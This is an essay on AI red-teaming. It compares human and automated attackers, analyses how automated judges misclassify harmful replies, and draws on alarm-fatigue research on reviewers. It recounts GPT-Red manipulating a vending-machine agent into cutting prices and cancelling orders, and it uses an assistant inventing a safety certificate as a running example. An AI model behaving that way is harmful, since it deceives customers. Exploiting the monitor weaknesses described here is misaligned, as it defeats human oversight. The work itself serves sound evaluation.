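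Lin and colleagues ran a follow-up test to separate carrying out an attack from noticing the opportunity for one. They chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints at five levels of detail. It found every flaw in at least one trial, mostly when the hints were more detailed. Given only the name of the machine, it found one of the four. It often missed the target and reported something else on the machine, always minor or unexploitable. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty was recognising patterns of vulnerability, not technical execution. They tried each combination of flaw and hint only once, and the underlying model, GPT-5, is now well behind the best available. But this is the most direct evidence in these studies that an agent can struggle to find goals that it is able to reach.

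AI developers now commonly test the same model with both people and automated attackers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers an automated attacker called Shade, scenarios from the human prompt-injection competitions, and a public bug bounty, in which outsiders can earn money by reporting faults. One of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) has separate sections for external red-teaming, a live bug bounty, reports from pilot users and an automated behavioural audit.

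Red-teaming reports are hard to turn into a list of what people and automated generators each found alone, because the methods often test for different things. Anthropic's 2026 automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 measured misaligned behaviour such as deception and found little of it. The internal and external red-teaming reported in the model's system card tested safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A fault found in only one of these exercises might have been outside the scope of the other. With little effort, developers could make the methods easier to compare by recording, for each accepted finding, which method found it first and whether the others had a reasonable chance of finding it.

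### Reaching a goal and discovering a failure

The prompt-injection scenarios and the Crucible challenges all came with a goal. GPT-Red's best-known exploit, an attack on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, also began with goals that someone had already identified as harmful. The researchers asked GPT-Red to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order, and it did all three.

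To discover an unlisted kind of failure, a tester has to recognize during the search that the behavior is a failure. A tester trying to get an AI agent to change prices might notice that it tells customers a snack is nut-free without having any information about the ingredients.

People who want to keep humans in red-teaming often cite human creativity. This can mean several things, and researchers have measured some of them. People solve some puzzles faster, though these tend to be quick ones. They found more of the severe flaws in one medical records system. Professionals searching the same network mostly found different things. None of these studies measured whether people discover more unlisted kinds of failure in an AI model than a generator does with the same time and access. Ganguli and colleagues' open-ended crowdworker exercise in 2022 came closest to the human half of that experiment,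 but they did not run a generator alongside it.

One argument for near-full automation is how quickly generators have improved. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described people as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. Nine months later, GPT-Red was far ahead of the average competitor on set goals, and it improved with more computing power. Generators can also run many more conversations than people can. If a failure appears once in 10,000 conversations, a red-teamer who holds 50 a day will need about 200 working days to see it once, whereas a generator might find it in an afternoon.

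Automated generators are also starting to choose scenarios, a task at which people are supposed to be better. *X-AgentRed* (October 2026) describes software that searches for situations where an agent with access to many services causes unintended or harmful outcomes. Across four target agents, it found 192 such situations, compared with 105 and 27 for two earlier systems. It also exercised about three times as many different tools as the first of those systems. One could argue from this that human discovery is a temporary substitute for better scenario generators, and that people would do more good by checking results than by looking for failures themselves.

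A defender of human-led discovery can accept all of these results, because they show how well software pursues failures that somebody has already described. A stronger search doesn't add new kinds of failure to look for. *X-AgentRed* still needs a judge with some idea of what counts as harmful, and it includes no comparison with human testers. The hint trials suggest that software sometimes lacks a description of the flaw rather than the skill to exploit it, since ARTEMIS had the technical ability to exploit flaws it had missed. Automation may even make human discovery more valuable, because once a person has noticed one invented certificate, a generator can look for thousands of variations that people would previously have had to write themselves.

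This second argument gives good reason to think that new goals have to come from somewhere, but weaker reason to think they have to come from a person. The two sides disagree about whether software can propose failures worth looking for and recognise them when they appear. A fair test would give people and generators the same unfamiliar model, the same amount of time and no list of harms. Reviewers who don't know the source of each report would then count the new kinds of failure. The test would also need a group of people directing generators, since they may find things that neither would find alone. Experiments with AI-assisted auditors have begun to test this possibility.

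Until somebody runs that test, the evidence justifies giving generators most of the work on set goals, but not the whole search. A team that keeps some human exploration risks wasting some hours if people turn out to add little. That is a smaller risk than missing whole categories of failure, which could happen to a team that drops human exploration and wouldn't show up in its attack success rate.

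## How automated judges filter the results, and where they err

An attack generator can hold 10,000 conversations with the shop's assistant overnight, and nobody will read them all. An automated judge sorts the replies first, and people usually see only the ones it flags. The judge's rule therefore determines both the attack success rate and which failures a person can notice.

### Three kinds of judge

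The simplest judge searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This makes some sense when the target should refuse every question in the test. It would be useless at the online shop, where the judge would flag nearly every reply because a truthful answer about a toy also contains no refusal.

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise certain categories of harm, such as violence or hate speech. An invented safety certificate fits none of the usual categories, so a classifier would probably not flag it.

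A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it has a rubric, a set of written scoring instructions. Some rubrics are a single instruction to score harm from 1 to 5, and others are long lists of rules. A judge that can search the shop's database could catch the fake certificate if its rubric includes checking whether any certificate cited in the reply is missing from the database.

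Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers. To judge results, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used refusal matching and 13 used people, often in combination. Only five papers included their own definition of harm, while 23 borrowed one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge and 23 gave none.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges on the same responses. The table shows what four of them would have sent to reviewers, measured against the team's human labels.

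| Judge | Flagged | Real failures flagged | Precision | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 68 | 41 | 60% | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 35 |

The HarmBench classifier gives reviewers the cleanest queue, but it flags only unambiguous examples of what the attacker asked for. It missed 16 failures by Llama 3, one of the two target models, and 14 of them were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. A team that read only this queue would have little idea that the model wrote fake news. OpenAI's Moderation tool has no category for misinformation. It also scores the reply without the question, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

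Flagging a refusal is an error, but some disagreements between judges come from different ideas of harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and the Moderation tool flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the language-model judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the target did what the attacker asked from whether the result could hurt anyone. In their own labels, a reply about weapons or hacking counted as a failure if it gave steps, even ones that would not work, while a fake news reply counted only if it could cause harm.

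To compare the judges with the human labels, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The Moderation tool agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92%, but kappa is only 0.21 because harmless responses were so common that chance alone would have produced 90% agreement. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time.

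The best of the eight judges, with a kappa of 0.81, was a language model that was given written criteria and gave yes-or-no answers. All eight judges agreed in passing 918 of the responses and flagging 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 labelled failures.

### What a low base rate does to the queue

Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 overnight replies, or 100, are real failures. A judge with an 85% hit rate flags 85 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 12%, it also flags 1,188 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Reviewers then get a queue of 1,273 replies, of which 6.7%, about one in 15, are real failures. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the queue shrinks to 283 replies, of which 30% are real failures.

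Improving the hit rate would help precision much less. Harmless replies outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so each percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 99 harmless replies to the queue, while the same rise in the hit rate adds one failure. A judge that caught every failure but still had a 12% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 7.8%.

Real judges have error rates in this range. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 judge and a keyword-matching judge with the majority vote of three experts. Both judges missed 13.2% of the failures, but the GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless responses, compared with 53.2% for the keyword judge. The last two rows below apply those rates to the same 10,000 replies.

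| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 85% | 12% | 1,273 | 6.7% |
| Example, catching every failure | 100% | 12% | 1,288 | 7.8% |
| Example, with fewer false alarms | 85% | 2% | 283 | 30% |
| GPT-4 judge | 86.8% | 4.8% | 562 | 15% |
| Keyword judge | 86.8% | 53.2% | 5,354 | 1.6% |

At two minutes a reply, one person would need about 42 hours to read the queue of 1,273 and about nine and a half hours to read the queue of 283. These estimates exclude any effect that so many false alarms may have on the reader's attention. Each queue omits 15 real failures, which people will find only if the team also samples replies that the judge did not flag.

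### Many samples, one false flag

Attack software often tries the same request many times and reports a success if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose all the replies are harmless and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability *f*. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes all *N* replies is (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

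If the false-alarm rate *f* is 1%, the judge has a 63% chance of reporting at least one successful attack on a model that behaved well in all 100 replies, even though most teams would be happy with a rate that low.

An attack called Best-of-N, which repeatedly resamples slightly altered versions of a request, can make as many as 10,000 attempts. To keep the chance of at least one false flag across those attempts to 5%, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 195,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true because replies to the same request tend to resemble each other. The resemblance makes a false flag somewhat less likely than calculated, but a judge that wrongly flags one reply will probably wrongly flag several.

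In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. In the example of 100 harmless replies, the chance of three or more false flags is about 8%, compared with 63% for at least one.

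### Judges that share their mistakes

A team might try to shorten its queue by passing the flagged replies through a second judge. Suppose this judge also has an 85% hit rate and a 12% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. It would keep 72 of the 85 real failures and 143 of the 1,188 false alarms, raising precision from 6.7% to 34%. If both judges made the same mistakes, the second would remove nothing.

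*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that automated judges share many of their mistakes. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, using five methods, including asking directly. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. They compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

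For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better. When the researchers asked the harmful question directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

Changing the threshold for flagging would not have fixed this. For responses from one target model, Llama 3.1, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 64% corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.5. Llama Guard 3 had a *d′* of 3.6 on the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled.

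For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either. When three judges mislabelled a response, the accuracy of the fourth fell as low as 17%. If their errors had been independent, that accuracy would have stayed just above 50%.

The title's comparison with a coin flip needs qualifying, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are refusals that any judge can recognise, and a judge guesses on the other 100. It will classify about 95% of all the responses correctly, but only about 50% of the difficult ones. Earlier validations that found high agreement for the same judges could therefore also be correct.

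Because of this selection, the study cannot show how accurate the judges are across a full set of replies or how many failures StrongREJECT missed. It does describe the kind of queue reviewers would get if StrongREJECT sorted the replies first, and it suggests that the four other judges could do little to shorten it.

Some apparent errors may also be differences in standards. The human raters scored the model's willingness to comply, even if its answer was wrong or useless, and not every automated judge does. The judges are also old. The HarmBench classifier, for example, uses Llama 2, a model from 2023.

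*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, which makes 6,642, the total also given in the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper also describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set, but they are 22%. It reports that the ratings became less common from 1 to 5, which fits 22% and rules out 78%. So by the human ratings, nearly four in five of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

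### Why newer judges agree better with people

Studies from late 2026 report much better results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether responses matched a reference answer. Its kappa with two human annotators was 0.92 and 0.90, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.94. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used language-model judges to detect models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored. Two people labelled a sample without seeing the judges' answers. Measured against those labels, the judges had a precision of 91% and a hit rate of 86%. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual verdict on safety in 269 of 300 randomly chosen interactions. However, the manual check included a review of the disagreements, so the judge's answers may have influenced the manual verdicts.

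Stronger models explain some of the improvement. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same rubric and the same replies to 900 attacks on each of two target models. The judges classified each reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share they marked as compliance.

| Judge | Replies from Qwen 2.5 | Replies from Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
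| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Human volunteers (estimate from a sample) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

The smallest Llama judge labelled none of Gemma's 900 replies as compliance, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because both recognised the many plain refusals. Of the 128 replies that Gemini marked as compliance, the Llama judge marked 96 as evasion and 32 as refusals. The rubric described evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or general education, and some attacks got the target to present a harmful answer in those forms. The small judges seem to have classified these replies by their form and overlooked their content.

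A reviewer who received only the replies marked as compliance would have had nothing to read and might have concluded that the model was safe. Bin Safi recommends printing how often each judge used each label, which requires no human labels. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance is a reason to read some of the evasions. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smaller gpt-oss model labeled slightly more replies as compliance than the larger one did. The human estimates are rough, about as precise as estimates from random samples of 59 and 33 replies.

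An automated judge's agreement with people depends on the sample of responses as well as the strength of the judge. *DoubtProbe* (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge responses drawn at random from each type of attack. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority vote of three experts was 0.983, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.991, which suggests that most of the responses were easy to label. But easy samples cannot explain every good result. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 185 responses that deliberately included extra unsafe ones. The model reached a kappa of 0.86 with a person who had not seen its labels.

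Agreement also depends on the question. Checking a response against a reference answer leaves little room for opinion, but deciding whether an AI agent has shared too much of someone's private information depends on who is receiving it and why. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four recent models disagreed substantially with one another on these privacy questions. Every pair of models agreed more once the researchers added people's judgments of the same case to the prompt. That helps with cases people have already considered, but no such judgments exist for a new kind of failure.

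People disagree on hard cases too, and merging their labels into one can hide this. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examined automated judges on coding tasks, found that merging labels often made the judge appear to match or surpass people in cases where the people disagreed.

A judge that works well on one target model or style of attack may not work well on another. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent safety judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave for some target models. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), simple changes that left the harm in a response intact raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and answers. None had both the best hit rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, and attacks using acrostics lowered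 the hit rate of all seven.

The reference labels in that study came mostly from other AI models. Three strong models judged each response. When they all agreed, the researchers accepted the label and had experts check a random 20% of such cases. When they disagreed, a fourth model reviewed the case, and experts checked between 40% and 80% of those cases. This sensibly concentrates experts' time on doubtful cases, but if all three models make the same mistake, the case looks clear and there is an 80% chance that no expert will check it.

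### When success rates can be compared

All of these errors affect the attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that the rates of different attacks or models can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison gave the first method 392 responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if the best one succeeded, but gave the rival only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being a real success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug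 with three-year survival on the old one.

They also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two studies used different judges, but most of that attack's success rate could have come from repeated attempts.

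An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests used to measure it. In one published set of ten "harmful" requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Even a judge that identified compliance perfectly would produce a misleading rate from such a set.

Validity can also fail because of the judge. If *α* is the true failure rate, *h* the judge's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the expected success rate is

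*hα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. For model A, it flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For model B, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured success rate is 60%. Model B looks much less safe, although the only difference is in the errors the judge makes.

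In the overnight run, where the true failure rate is 1%, the judge with a 12% false-alarm rate would report a success rate of 12.7%. A team that knows *h* and *f* can work backwards:

*α* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

This gives (12.73% − 12%) / (85% − 12%), which is the correct 1%. But if the team had estimated the false-alarm rate at 11.5%, it would get 1.7%. To estimate a 12% false-alarm rate to within half a point with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 16,000 harmless replies, more than the whole run contains. So when failures are rare, the correction is practical only if the judge raises few false alarms.

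Judges also err in different directions, so a team cannot assume that reported success rates are too high. The small judges in Bin Safi's test counted far too few successes. The judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) erred the other way, counting many human-labelled refusals as compliance and few compliant replies as refusals.

Automated judges can still identify large differences between attacks despite these problems. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested rated the same one of two attacks as stronger, by at least 58 percentage points. The judges were less consistent on small differences between models. By the human labels, one attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while the Moderation tool put them at 3.5%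 and 7.7%, so a paper could have presented either model as safer depending on which judge it used.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their argument to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. One confirmed transcript containing the invented certificate proves that the shop's assistant can produce it, and the shop can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it happens.

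## How a stream of mostly false alarms changes reviewers' attention

In the overnight run at the online shop, the automated judge with a 12% false-alarm rate flagged 1,273 replies, of which 85 were real failures. A reviewer who works through that queue dismisses about 14 harmless replies for every failure. People who monitor hospital patients and computer networks have worked with ratios like this for decades. After many alarms that need no action, they respond to alarms more slowly or weakly, which is usually called alarm fatigue.

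Reviewers may miss real failures for several reasons. They may learn to distrust an alarm because it is usually wrong. They may have more alarms than they have time to check, even if every alarm is genuine. They may also miss targets because targets are rare, which happens even when there is no alarm. One reviewer facing 1,273 replies could have all three problems, but the remedies differ. For example, hiring a second reviewer reduces the overload, but failures remain just as rare.

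### Distrust of an unreliable alarm

Suppose a reviewer opens a flagged reply, looks up the certificate number and finds that it is genuine. After thirty genuine certificates, the reviewer expects the next one to be genuine too, and looks it up later, less carefully or not at all. The expectation is usually right, so the shortcut saves time and seems harmless, but it can cause the reviewer to miss a fake certificate.

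*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier laboratory work in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People acted on the alarm at roughly those rates, which is a poor strategy without other information. If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, somebody who always acts on an alarm that is right 75% of the time will be right 75% of the time, while somebody who acts on a random 75% of the alarms will be right only 62.5% of the time. In other experiments, people who could not check alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. Those who could check responded more slowly because checking took time.

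In 2001 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. A reviewer complies with the shop's judge by investigating the replies it flags and relies on it by leaving the other 8,727 unread.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is a reviewer's readiness to act on a flag, while misses mainly reduce reliance, which is the reviewer's trust that unflagged replies are safe to skip. A reviewer who has found a fake certificate among the unflagged replies will want to read more of them. In red-teaming, the reviewer sees every false alarm but hardly any misses, so distrust of the flags can grow quickly while the team stays confident in the unflagged replies.

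Compliance and reliance also affect each other. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task and a monitoring task with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while the misses appeared to affect only reliance. A reviewer who is tired of false flags might likewise stop assuming that the replies the judge didn't flag are fine. The reviewer could then usefully check a sample of those replies, but a long queue of false alarms leaves little time for it.

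### Overload and delay in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. If each audible alarm took a minute to check, checking the alarms for two patients would take more than six hours of nursing time a day. When alarms arrive faster than staff can check them, staff have to postpone some, check them less thoroughly, or silence a whole category.

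In a study by Drew and colleagues, four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. Excluding one unusual patient, the study had 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm. Only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

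A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One produced 45% of those the nurse scientists examined, apparently because the heart signal was weak in some of the electrode readings. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. One badly chosen rule, such as flagging every reply that contains a certificate number, could flood a red team's queue in the same way.

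Unlike Drew and colleagues, who counted alarms, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how staff responded to them, in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions needed any action in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward. The researchers also timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. The table groups these alarms by how many alarms needing no action the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

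| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered half / three-quarters | Ward: minutes until nurses had answered half / three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 / 8.0 | 9.8 / 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median was shortest after the heaviest exposure, but the long delays became much longer. The bottom row is the least certain because it includes only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

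These delays are consistent with alarm fatigue, but they may have another cause. A child whose monitor alarms constantly may be sicker, and the nurse may be busy with another task for that child or with another patient. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness.

Bonafide, Localio and colleagues' larger follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients. Nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in their shifts and when they had only one patient, which suggests that tiredness and workload matter. They also responded faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention. This fits the idea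 that nurses learn to distrust alarms, since one useful alarm would restore some trust.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller delays at other hospitals. It analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second. Low-severity alarms typically took 132 seconds to confirm, and every 4.8 extra alarms an hour added a second. Confirming an alarm may involve less than going to see a patient, so these times can't be compared directly with the nurses' times in the films. They do suggest that staff can still respond quickly to severe alarms while letting the others wait.

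### What security analysts call false

Analysts in security operations centres decide which alerts about a company's networks to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on this work. At one large site, researchers could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. Analysts under this kind of load skim by severity score, trust the tool's ranking too much, or write rules that suppress whole classes of alert. Suppression can continue after the reason for it has gone, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions meant to remove false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

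Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities. These are the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in accuracy during a shift:

Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

where *Q*(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy after *t* hours. A site has alert fatigue if any of the three exceeds what it is prepared to tolerate. This is at least measurable, but a centre with too few staff will leave alerts undecided even if everyone in it is fresh and attentive. Like the first hospital films, the definition does not separate fatigue from workload.

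Analysts sometimes call an alarm false even though the tool detected something real. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven centres. Its title comes from an analyst who put the share of false positives at 99%. When analysts explained what they meant, most of these alarms turned out to be "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, one tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java that many companies knowingly run.

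Other alarms were wrong. A furniture seller's system reported a database attack whenever a customer bought a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command. Better detection would fix that, but to fix the Java alarm, the organisation has to decide what it wants to know.

The shop's judge could produce both kinds of false alarm. If it marks a genuine certificate as fake, it has made an error. If it flags the assistant for swearing when the assistant has only quoted the slogan on a novelty mug, it has detected the swear word correctly, and somebody should change the rubric. If a reviewer records both as "false alarm", the team can't tell whether to fix the judge or the rubric.

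Alahmadi and colleagues collected opinions, which can show that analysts find the alarms tedious but not that they miss more attacks. Some of the interviews suggest the opposite problem, since analysts who worked for outside clients were often afraid not to report an alarm and so passed on too many.

### An experiment on false-alarm rates

Layman and Roden tested the effect directly by asking 52 volunteers, recruited mainly from computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, to play junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned one user who had logged in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than the journey would take. The participants consulted a guide to travel times and innocent explanations, then decided whether to escalate the alarm to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Nobody told the participants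 how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in true alarms escalated was not. Most of the drop in precision follows from the base rate alone, though Layman and Roden conclude that a high false-alarm rate makes analysts less precise. The averages in the table imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%. Analysts with the first group's error rates would have had a precision of about 31% on the second group's alarms.

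Sensitivity (*d′*), the ability to tell true alarms from false ones, was about 1.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The response criterion (*c*), which is higher when people are more reluctant to escalate, rose from about −0.1 to 0.1. At most, the people who saw more false alarms became slightly more reluctant to escalate, and with only seven true alarms each, even that could be chance.

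The second group spent 21 seconds on each alarm, compared with 16 in the first, whereas one would expect people who had stopped caring to spend less time. One participant reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". The experiment lasted under an hour, so it could hardly reproduce months of shift work, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration.

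The correct classification of some alarms was also debatable. The alarms imitated real ones from the university's network, and Roden and Layman (2020) mention in *Cry Wolf* that two of the "false" alarms involved nearly impossible journeys. Many participants escalated these two, and a cautious professional might have done the same.

In a 2012 experiment by Varun Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden cite, one group trained on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. On the same test afterward, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that seeing many harmless cases doesn't make up for seeing few real ones. It also casts doubt on Roden's suggestion, in an earlier write-up with Layman and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), that frequent false alarms may even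 help analysts by teaching them what normal activity looks like.

People can also find false alarms hard to recognise. In a small experiment for *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants who worked without assistance judged none of the false positives correctly, although they were right about most of the other alerts. Participants got 54% of the false positives right with one form of AI guidance and none with another.

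### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for a target in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. To explain this prevalence effect, Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each image without a target leads people to give up slightly sooner on the next, until they stop searching before they would normally have found a target.

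Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
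|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting people correct their answers removed most of the effect. Among people who could not correct them, the false alarm rate also fell, from 0.7% when tools were common to 0.06% when they were rare. Based on these averages, people could tell a tool from a toy equally well in both cases (*d′* was about 3.7), but they were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare (*c* rose from 0.6 to 1.4).

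Later research suggests the effect is harder to cure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. If they are right, letting people correct their answers would help less in long, dull work, because people whose minds had wandered would not realize they had missed a target.

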